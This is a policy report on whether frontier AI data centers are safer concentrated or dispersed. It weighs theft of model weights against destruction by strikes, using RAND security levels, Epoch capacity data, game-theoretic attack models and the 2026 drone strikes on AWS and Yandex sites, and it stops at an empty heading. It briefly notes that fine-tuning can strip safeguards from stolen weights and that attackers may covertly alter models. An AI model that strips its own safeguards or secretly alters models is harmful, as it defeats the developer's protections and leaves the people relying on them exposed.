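# Concentrating or Dispersing Frontier AI Data Centers as a Security Strategy

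## What is being protected, and what it means to concentrate or disperse it

Companies train and run the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, in data centers that can each draw as much electricity as a city. Some security specialists want to concentrate this work in a few heavily defended campuses, because each extra site gives a thief another way in. Others want to disperse it across many sites in different regions, so that no single missile strike, grid failure or flood can stop most of it.

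People who favor concentrating data centers and people who favor dispersing them often worry about different losses, so part of their disagreement goes away once they specify what a data center holds. The case for concentration comes mainly from people who worry about theft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, data center operators and chip providers, who are working on a security standard meant to withstand the most capable states. The case for dispersal gained attention after Iranian drones hit cloud data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Rina Chandran wrote in Rest of World that countries were considering smaller, distributed sites instead of giant server hubs, and a blog post, *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*,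 took up the argument. The concern there is that civilian and military data are stored together on cloud servers, and it has little to do with AI models.

### What a thief takes and what a bomb destroys

A trained AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of the task force, described weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centers, though staff at some developers still had copies on their own hardware and laptops at the time.

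In the report on which most later work in this field builds, the research organization RAND (2024) put the storage size of a frontier model in the terabytes and expected it to grow. Although this is large for a file, it takes up very little space compared with most industrial assets. One terabyte fits on a consumer disk and takes a little over thirteen minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second link.

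The thief's gain is out of proportion to those minutes of effort. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, excluding data and research. To run the model, someone with the weights needs only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and chips for inference, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Theft also weakens the developer's safety measures. Many of them are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have removed such safeguards by further training on relatively few examples, without reducing the model's capabilities.

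Once a copy of a model is stolen, nobody can take it back. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Unlike theft, which is permanent but leaves the victim's machines running, destruction stops the machines but can be undone with money and time. If a fire or a missile destroys the disks at one site, the company can restore the weights from a backup elsewhere, although that backup is one more copy to guard. The company also has to buy new chips and find a powered, cooled building to put them in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the fastest builders take up to two years to get from empty land to a working facility.

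Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which here means keeping the weights secret, from availability, which means keeping the computing capacity working. A third term, integrity, means that nobody has secretly altered the model or its training data. Thiergart worries about secret alteration as much as about theft. An attacker who wants to alter a model quietly usually has to get inside first, so the number of sites affects the risk of covert sabotage in much the same way as the risk of theft.

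### Capacity, copies and people

"Concentrated" and "dispersed" are ambiguous here because they can describe at least three things a company has: computing capacity (the chips, with their power and cooling), readable copies of the weights, and people with access.

The word "readable" matters in that list because an encrypted file is of little use to a thief who lacks the key. An encrypted backup whose key is kept elsewhere hardly counts as a copy for this purpose. But a processor has to work on the unencrypted weights, so on ordinary equipment every site that runs a model holds at least one readable copy of it. A company that spreads its chips across more sites therefore spreads readable copies too. Jang concludes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are no safer than the least secure chip or data center that runs them. Confidential computing, which uses hardware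 that keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, is one attempt to reduce this exposure.

As early as the second of its five levels of protection, RAND calls for a company to hold all copies of a model's weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, since many other controls depend on knowing where the copies are. Those systems could still be spread across many buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining a model's weights to the data center that trained it and maybe a few others. This is mainly to help inspectors rather than to prevent theft, because an inspector who must monitor all use of a model has to account for every place where it could run. A country could still own hundreds of other data centers under this scheme, as long as they ran something else.

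The experts RAND interviewed disagreed over how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this conflict by letting staff use the weights through narrow software interfaces that make them difficult to copy.

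The engineers also don't live near the chips. Thiergart said that getting all the frontier engineers to "move to the desert" would be extremely hard because none of them want to. Most researchers at a developer with a single remote campus would still log in from a city. Their accounts, laptops and network links are all part of the attack surface, the points where an attacker could get in, and a fence around the campus doesn't protect them. Twenty sites running copies of a model that no employee can read could well expose it to fewer people than one campus with liberal access rules.

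### Who attacks, and the five security levels

Four kinds of adversary matter for the choice of layout. Criminal groups want something to sell or hold to ransom. Insiders already have authorized access, and may steal or sabotage on their own account or because someone has bribed or threatened them. The third kind is states that steal through their intelligence services and hackers, and the fourth is states that bomb. The same government can do both, but defenses against espionage seldom help much against missiles.

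RAND's scale grades the protection of weights by the attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and hackers who try every door without a particular target.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
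- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful of these.

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. A year earlier, RAND had judged that no one could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft rules for that level.

RAND's security levels do not measure protection against bombing. Its study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and leaves availability out of scope. Its catalog of 38 attack methods includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, but only as ways of reaching the weights. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability, so staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production. A campus could therefore meet the highest standard against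 theft and still be shut down by a single air raid.

Data centers are designed to keep out intruders and saboteurs, not to withstand missiles or military drones, according to security experts cited in the University of the Built Environment's *'The cloud is physical'*. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, explains that they are attractive targets because they are large, immobile, expensive, and dependent on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can hit instead. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare AI to air power, which also depends on airfields at known locations. Vogt and Kollars note, however, that being within a great power's borders protects the largest American and Chinese sites from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

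### How large the campuses are now

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The five largest in its data by power at the end of November 2026 were these:

| Site | Owner | Users | Power for computing (MW) | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
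| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. The megawatt figures cover only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch warns there that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The ranking also changes quickly. In early November, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW.

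Epoch follows 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing power, and the five in the table account for about 28 percent of that. Capacity is therefore concentrated in the largest sites, though no single campus holds close to a majority. Much of the world's AI computing is also outside the database. In September, the 86 sites then on Epoch's list held an estimated 44 percent of the world total. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a lease for a campus several times larger.

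Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with ten kilometers as a rule of thumb. A security planner would count two halls eight kilometers apart separately, because they need two fences and two sets of guards, and a bomber needs two aim points. In this report, a "site" means one data center, or an adjoining group of them, inside a common perimeter.

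### Four layouts

At one end of the range, a developer would keep everything on one campus, though no frontier developer quite does this. SpaceXAI perhaps comes nearest, since Epoch's June 2026 list of owners and users lists it as a user of only Colossus 2. But it shares that campus with two other companies, so people from three firms have some form of access.

The next layout is a few fortified campuses, which is what the strictest security proposals describe. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) outlines purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. Their systems would be split into separate partitions and use data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The developer would accept higher costs and slower work in exchange for having few entry points to guard.

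Google is the clearest example of a company with many regional sites. Epoch lists seventeen under Google DeepMind, from Oregon to Ohio. In May 2026 the largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 760,000 at Meta's record-holding campus. Losing any one Google site would hurt Google much less than losing Abilene would hurt OpenAI. Google also has seventeen perimeters to defend, though as far as is publicly known it controls them all itself.

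That last advantage disappears at the far end of the range, where a developer works from many sites abroad or in rented space. The June list shows Anthropic using six sites, all owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI or the smaller provider Fluidstack. Anthropic has since made plans to lease a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Australia, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates belongs to the Emirati company G42. In such places the landlord hires the guards and the host country writes the laws. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that even close allies may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings wants governments to ask which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions, but does not conclude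 that companies should stay at home. Its question is easier to answer for a rack of chips than for a readable copy of the weights.

Most large developers mix these layouts. OpenAI uses giant campuses and rents them.

### Why companies cluster and spread anyway

Operators chose the locations of today's data centers for reasons other than security. They build large sites because these are cheaper to run, as the University of the Built Environment notes, and because having more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models. They also build near one another. Epoch finds many new sites close to major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the American Midwest and South, with fifteen of its tracked sites in Texas alone. Cheap energy leads operators to build outside cities, and Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of planned new facilities in the United States are rural.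 Remote campuses are easier to fence off, but engineers refuse to move to such places.

The same need for power also forces companies to spread out. Brookings reports that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and some counties have moratoriums on new data centers. Other countries offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies, and Gulf states bring their own capital. Latency, the delay between a request and its answer, favors running inference near users, while training can happen almost anywhere. A company that considered only its costs would tend to put training in a few huge places and inference in many. Because inference needs the finished weights, the company's most valuable file, this arrangement puts readable copies of them at the largest number of sites.

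Using several suppliers also encourages dispersal. Jang reports that Anthropic trains and deploys its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that since November 2025 it has had partnerships with all three of the largest cloud providers. This gets it more chips than one supplier could offer, and each kind of chip has a different security design.

Arguments about particular sites tend to be about issues other than whether to concentrate or disperse data centers. The Queensland campus received a federal environmental clearance on November 24, 2026. Within days, Voltgrid News reported that a Shell subsidiary had objected and wanted the local council to hold the project until the subsidiary's gas operations were protected.

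## Why theft and destruction pull in opposite directions

A thief has to break into only one of the sites that hold a readable copy of the weights, while an attacker who wants to stop all of a developer's computing has to knock out every site. Each extra site therefore makes theft easier and a complete shutdown harder, and basic probability theory gives the size of both effects.

### One success, or all of them

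Let p be the chance that somebody steals the weights from a given site within a year. Suppose that each of n sites runs this risk independently, so that a break-in at one doesn't change the odds at the others. The chance that every site gets through the year safely is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one theft is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, for illustration, a developer with one site has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and a developer with five has a 9.6% chance. The risk is slightly less than five times as high because in some years thieves would succeed at two sites and gain nothing from the second copy.

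For destruction, let q be the chance that an attacker knocks out a given site. The chance of losing all n sites is

q^n

If q is 10%, a developer with one site has a 10% chance of losing everything, and a developer with five sites has a one in 100,000 chance. Few attackers would need to destroy all five, since losing most of its capacity would cripple a developer. The chance of losing at least three of the five sites is 0.86%.

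Reliability engineers distinguish series systems, which work only if every part works, from parallel systems, which work as long as one part does. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, finds that results for the defender of a parallel system are the same as results for the attacker of a series system. Keeping the weights secret is like a series system, and keeping at least some computing capacity running is like a parallel one.

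Dispersal leaves the average loss of capacity unchanged but replaces a rare catastrophe with smaller, fairly frequent losses. With one site, a 10% chance of losing everything means an average loss of 10%. With five equal sites, each facing an independent 10% risk, there is a 59% chance of losing none, 33% of losing one, 7% of losing two and less than 1% of losing more. The average loss is still 10%, but the chance of losing at least one site rises from 10% to 41%.

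Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on spare capacity. If the developer needs only 80% of its chips, its average shortfall below that level is 8% of total capacity with one site but 1.8% with five, because it can lose one of the five sites without falling short. If it needs every chip, and each missing chip does equal harm, the expected harm is the same for both layouts. If one training run spans all five sites and stops whenever any of them fails, the run is a series system, like the secrecy of the weights, and dispersal raises the chance of an interruption from 10% to 41%.

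### When the defense budget is fixed

So far p and q have stayed the same however many sites there are. In practice guards and walls cost money, and a developer that adds sites without adding to its budget defends each of them less well. The usual way to model this is a contest formula, in which the chance v that an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D:

v = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

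The exponent m is the intensity of the contest, which determines how much an advantage in effort affects the chance of success. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and every attack has a 50% chance of success. At m = 1, the chance equals the attacker's share of the total effort. As m grows, the contest approaches winner-take-all, where the side that exerts slightly more effort is certain to win. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, give the example of an attacker with twice the defender's resources, who succeeds two times in three at m = 1 and four times in five at m = 2.

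Now let m = 1, A = 1 and D = 19. An attack on a single site succeeds with probability 1/20, or 5%. If the developer divides the same budget over five sites, each gets 3.8. The outcome then depends on the attacker's goal and whether the attacker must divide its effort too.

| Attacker | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Thief who puts all effort into one site | 5% | 21% |
| Thief who divides the effort over all sites | 5% | 23% |
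| Thief who can make the full effort at every site | 5% | 69% |
| Bomber who divides the effort, destroying three or more | 5% | 0.12% |
| Bomber who divides the effort, destroying all five | 5% | about 3 in 10 million |
| Bomber who can make the full effort at every site, destroying three or more | 5% | 6.5% |

To bring the first thief's chance of success back down to 5%, the developer would have to defend every site with an effort of 19, spending five times as much in total. Against the bomber who divides the effort, the developer could spend about three quarters of its budget on splitting up and the rest on defense, and its chance of losing a majority of the sites would still be no higher than the 5% chance of losing everything if it were all at one site.

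The last row of the table weakens the case for dispersal. In that row, the attacker has enough missiles or drones to hit every site as hard as it would have hit a single one, so each thinly defended site is more likely to be lost than one strongly defended site would be. Dispersal slightly raises the chance of losing most of the capacity, from 5% to 6.5%, and raises the average loss from 5% to 21%. It still makes total loss very unlikely, at about 0.04%. But much of the benefit in the table comes from forcing the attacker to divide limited resources among the sites.

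A higher intensity makes dispersal look worse for secrecy, at least when the defender is the stronger side. At m = 2, a thief succeeds against the single site 0.28% of the time, and against any one of the five weaker sites 6.5% of the time by concentrating on it. That is a 23-fold increase, compared with about fourfold at m = 1. Nobody can look up m for a data center, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size. Hausken calls choosing the formula and its parameters an important empirical issue, and *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks* (Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang, 2025) still lists checking such models against real data as an open challenge.

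### What the literature on separation proves

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a budget between building extra elements and protecting them, and an attacker who may spread its effort over all the elements or only some. Their companion work on separation considers a system with no spare capacity that is split into N equal parts, with both sides spreading their effort evenly. Splitting then leaves the expected damage unchanged, even if it costs nothing, because each part gets less defense but also faces less attack, and the two changes cancel out. Since splitting does cost something, the defender ends up slightly worse off.

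Separation can still help the defender in their model in two ways. If there is enough spare capacity that any single surviving part can meet the whole demand, splitting is worthwhile, and the amount worth spending on it rises with the number of parts. Splitting can also change how much the outcome depends on resources. Hausken and Levitin consider missiles of limited precision fired at an industrial plant. A large plant is easy to hit, so the outcome depends heavily on who has more resources, while luck matters more when the targets are small and scattered. Splitting therefore lowers m, which helps the weaker side. A private company under attack from a state is probably the weaker side, so this effect would favor dispersal against bombing. It would work against a developer that had outspent its attackers.

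A defender does worse when it must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. Clark and Konrad (2007) analyze this case in *Asymmetric Conflict* and find that, with many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage at each one. Sometimes its best choice is to give up without spending anything.

*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2017) puts both kinds of system into one model. Kovenock and Roberson assume that the two sides commit their forces at the same time, and that whoever commits more to a target is certain to win it. They use "exposure" to measure how much the layout handicaps the defender. Exposure equals n, the number of targets, if the network fails when any one target is lost, and 1/n if the attacker has to take them all.

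When the defender is strong enough, its expected payoff after defense spending is the value it places on the system, minus the product of exposure and the value the attacker places on winning. If the system is worth 10 to the defender and winning is worth 1 to the attacker, the defender's expected payoff with one site is 9. If losing any one site is fatal, the payoff falls to 5 with five sites and to zero with ten. If the attacker needs all five of five sites, the payoff rises to 9.8.

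The models differ on whether a thief should attack one site or all of them. Kovenock and Roberson find that under winner-take-all rules the attacker strikes a single target at random, whereas in Clark and Konrad's softer contest, which they use as a contrast, it attacks every target. The table above fits that pattern, since at m = 1 the thief does slightly better by trying every site. People seem to prefer one target under either rule. In an experiment Kovenock and Roberson report, attackers hit a single random target more than 80% of the time under the winner-take-all rule. Under the softer rule, they did so almost 45% of the time and attacked all the targets less than 30% of the time. The thief's strategy makes little difference to the choice of layout, because either kind of thief gains from extra sites.

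### An attacker who looks first

An attacker who can see the defenses before choosing a target has a further advantage. Two papers titled *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005; Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson 2007) model an attacker who observes how well each site is defended and then strikes just one. In their model, the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each site. Spending more can make any site safer, but never perfectly safe.

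In this setting, fortifying one campus stops some attacks but makes the developer's other sites more likely targets. Past a certain point, extra protection at the strong site does harm. Bier shows that a defender who can't improve its weak sites can be better off throwing money away than spending it on a site that is already very secure.

Bier also finds that as the number of equally valuable sites grows, the chance that the attacker picks any particular one shrinks toward zero, while the cost of defending it stays about the same. Eventually the best policy is to defend none of them. Bier concludes that "it is a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets" and advises focusing on a few attractive targets or making attacks costlier for the attacker.

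Bier wrote about cities and water systems, whose number a government can't easily change, but an AI developer can choose how many sites hold its weights. A thief who steals any one readable copy has the whole model, so a developer with many copies is in roughly the position Bier describes. Its defense costs grow with every site, even though all the sites hold the same secret. The more natural lesson for a developer is to keep readable copies at fewer sites, rather than to leave many sites undefended.

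Bier also finds that if a separate owner defends each site, as can happen when a developer rents data centers, the owners spend too much in total, because each gains by pushing the attacker toward the others. But Bier notes that in computer security, one owner's precautions may also protect everyone connected to it, and then owners spend too little. Bier's model also assumes that each owner suffers the loss at its own site, whereas a landlord loses much less than its tenant does if a thief copies the tenant's weights. Underspending therefore seems the more likely problem for a developer that rents.

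### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption in the simple formulas, though a common one, is that the risks at different sites are independent. *Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017), for example, assumes that an attacker's successes on different cloud servers are independent. But a developer's sites usually run much of the same software, and some of its staff can log in to all of them. Suppose that half of each site's 2% risk of theft comes from such shared causes. With five sites, the risk of theft from at least one is then about 5.9% instead of 9.6%. If all of the risk were shared, it would stay at 2% however many sites there were, because any flaw or corrupt employee that gave an attacker access to one site would give access to all of them.

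Shared causes of failure weaken the case for dispersal against destruction much more. Suppose each site still has a 10% chance of failing, but one percentage point of that comes from an event that disables all five at once, such as a malicious software update or a war in which the enemy strikes every site. The chance of total loss rises from one in 100,000 to 1%, and the chance of losing at least three sites roughly doubles, to 1.6%. Shared grids and weather can have a similar effect.

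Correlation thus makes the two layouts more alike. A developer could reduce this correlation by running different software at each site, so that no single flaw stops them all. That would help keep capacity running, but it would also give a thief five different systems to search, and a flaw in any one of them would be enough.

Hausken suggests merging parts that depend strongly on one another into one larger part before doing any arithmetic. By that rule, five data centers on one administrator network count as one target for some hackers but five for a bomber.

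Some spending also protects every site at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) starts with sites that must each be defended separately, then adds border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all of them if they succeed. For a developer, the equivalents would be secure software, staff vetting and a team that watches for intrusions. Suppose half of the earlier budget of 19 buys protection that counts in full at all five sites, and the developer divides the other half equally among them. Each site then has a defense of 11.4, and a thief who picks one succeeds 8.1% of the time instead of 21%. This considerably weakens the case for concentration, at least against hackers. The effect is much smaller for physical defense, since a wall or an air defense battery protects only what is near it.

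A shared defense can also act as an outer layer. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* models an attacker who must first break through the shared defense, then defeat one element of a series system or every element of a parallel one. If the outer layer is a company-wide login system, a thief who gets past it can still choose the easiest site behind it.

A thief's freedom to choose a site matters most when some sites are less secure than others. Suppose a theft attempt has a 1% chance of success at each of four sites and a 6% chance at a fifth. A thief who gets one attempt and picks a site at random succeeds 2% of the time, the same as against a single site of average security. A thief who knows which site is weakest succeeds 6% of the time. Extra sites therefore add risk whenever one of them falls below standard, even if thieves make no more attempts than before.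 A weak site is less helpful to an attacker who wants to destroy every site, because that attacker must also defeat the strongest one.

In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) finds that fixing a weak site poses a dilemma when only the defender knows which site is weak. Kovenock and Roberson describe the problem as wanting to protect the most vulnerable targets without signaling to the attacker which ones they are. Bier mostly favors announcing defenses, because that steers attackers away from valuable targets, but makes an exception for hackers who don't know which machine holds the information they want. If only one of five similar sites holds the weights and the thief gets a single blind attempt, secrecy cuts the chance of theft to a fifth of what it would be if the thief knew the site.

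Sites also differ in size, which affects the risk to capacity but not the risk to weights. If a developer has 60% of its chips at one campus and 10% at each of four others, and every site has the same 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing most of the capacity is 10%, the same as with a single site. But if all five sites hold readable weights, the risk of theft is still 9.6%. This layout has the full theft risk of dispersal and hardly any of its protection against a crippling strike. Giving the big campus most of the guards makes sense for protecting chips but is a mistake for protecting weights, because a copy at the smallest site is just as useful to a thief.

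However, n can differ between the theft formula and the destruction formula, because in the first it is the number of readable copies and in the second it is the number of places with working chips. Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012), in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, separate the two by dividing information into blocks that are useless unless someone has them all. Using more blocks makes theft harder, and keeping spare copies of each block makes destruction harder.

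For example, a file could be split into two blocks, with three copies of each block and every copy kept at a separate store. If each store has the same 2% risk of theft and 10% risk of destruction as before, a thief who needs both blocks succeeds 0.35% of the time, compared with 2% for a whole file kept in one place. An attacker who needs to destroy every copy of either block succeeds 0.2% of the time, compared with 10%. This works for weights in storage, such as backups, but not for an ordinary site that runs the model, because that site still holds a full readable copy.

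## What the 2026 strikes on data centers destroyed, and how operators recovered

Two wars in 2026 produced the first substantial record of what bombing does to data centers. There had been a few earlier attacks, and Microsoft reported that Russia's first cruise missile targets in Ukraine in 2022 included government data centers. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites Microsoft's report and a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026. The best-documented cases involve Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Most of the firm numbers come from these two companies, which had to tell customers what they had lost.

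### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

AWS has one cloud region in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Each region consists of several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with a power supply separate from the other zones, and the zones act as backups for one another. The UAE region has three zones.

Iran began attacking Gulf states that host American bases after the United States and Israel started bombing it at the end of February. On the afternoon of March 1, what AWS called "objects" struck a data center in one of its UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut off the building's power and backup generators while it fought the fire, according to the AWS log quoted by 404 Media. AWS expected restoring connections to take several hours once it had permission to turn the power back on. By the next morning, a second zone had lost power and the third had connection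 problems. The Stack reported that AWS was telling customers to move important data out of the region.

Late on March 2, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a facility in Bahrain had damaged it. Its notice, quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. AWS described two of the three UAE zones as "significantly impaired", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

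These were general-purpose cloud sites, and there is no public sign that anyone was training a frontier model there. AI still played some part in making them targets. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US military runs some of its workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude, which it uses for some intelligence functions. An Iranian news agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain facility because of such military uses. At the time, it was not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

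A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. On July 21 Iran attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain again, this time with missiles. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026), a reprint of a CNN article, dates the first attack there to April 30. But AWS had already reported damage in March, so April 30 is probably when the second zone failed.

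On September 15, six months after the first strikes, AWS gave up on restoring any data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* understates the loss by describing it as data held at two facilities, since the damage in Bahrain covered more than one zone. Most customers had already set up again in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027.

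### Why neighboring zones failed together

Cloud providers design availability zones for accidents. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes them as backups for one another in case of a local failure, such as a fire or a power outage. Suppose accidents shut down each of three zones for a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the accidents are independent, two or more zones will be down together for about a minute and a half a year, so a service that needs any two of the three would almost never fail.

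That calculation is useless when an attacker sends drones to two zones at once. Nearly all of what happened in the Gulf had this kind of shared cause. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Zones in a region also depend on some of the same systems. AWS didn't report a direct hit on the third UAE zone, but in September its engineers were still working to restore it, along with infrastructure that the whole region shares.

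Operators have good reason to put zones close together, because distance slows down any database that keeps identical copies in two zones. A bank's database, for example, has to wait until both copies have recorded each payment. Before the October strikes, Yandex was planning a new zone near its existing data center in the Vladimir region. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* advertises a delay of less than one millisecond between the two and recommends the pair to banks and retailers. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so the two must be closer together than that. Zones that close are usually within range of the same drones, and the same air defenses may have to protect them both.

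Renting from a second cloud company nearby might not have helped either. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike in the region, including some owned by Google and Microsoft. The AWS customers who recovered did so by moving to regions outside the war zone.

### Outages without destroyed servers

A strike can stop a data center without hitting its servers. In the UAE the fire department cut the power, and in Bahrain the drone damaged the facility's infrastructure by coming down nearby. Kahn points out that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines are often exposed. He quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

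The probability q in the previous section, the chance that an attacker knocks out a site, therefore covers both interrupting the site's work and destroying its chips. Interruption is more likely, because servers that have lost only power or cooling can run again once someone repairs the supply. An interruption of a few weeks may still seriously harm a developer in a hurry, but much less than having to buy the chips again.

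It can be hard to tell at first which of the two has happened. The UAE zone whose data AWS could not recover was the first to catch fire, and AWS initially spoke of restoring its connections within hours. The company's notices list structural, power and water damage together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss came from the drones and how much from the firefighting.

### Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian data centers

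Russia bombed several Ukrainian data centers in September. An attack on September 25 hit Kyiv's Solomianskyi district, killing at least three people and injuring seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their internet connection and companies moved data abroad. Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence had been using the site it hit.

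Ukraine called its October strikes a response to these attacks. Within about four days, its drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers. They hit the first, in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. It caught fire, and Yandex shut it down. On October 9 they hit a second, in Kaluga, and knocked out several of its modules. That weekend they hit the third, in Vladimir, which shut down completely.

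Yandex coped fairly well with the loss of one site. It moved work from Sasovo to its other data centers, which were running normally, but warned customers that they might not be able to create new cloud resources. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to around 70 percent of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). After the third strike, Yandex said its remaining infrastructure was unstable and the platform was operating in emergency mode (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). A company with six sites may well have enough spare equipment to cover the loss of one, but keeping enough to cover the loss of three would be expensive.

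Yandex's sites at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir were already dispersed by ordinary standards. They are roughly 200 to 400 kilometers apart, so no single fire, flood or local power failure would have stopped all three. But each was within several hundred kilometers of Ukrainian territory, and Ukraine had enough long-range drones to hit one after another. This resembles the unfavorable case in the previous section, in which the attacker doesn't have to divide its effort among the sites. Fewer weapons could reach sites thousands of kilometers from any enemy, but that protection would come more from their distance from the attacker than from their distance from each other.

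The outages spread well beyond Yandex's own email, payment, file storage and taxi services. *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, reports that they also affected a restaurant chain's app, news websites, Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay customers could not access their money. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

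By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The company withdrew its annual revenue forecast the same day.

The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in the week after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Damage to an unfinished site can delay new capacity, but it doesn't interrupt service to customers.

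### Conflicting accounts of the damage

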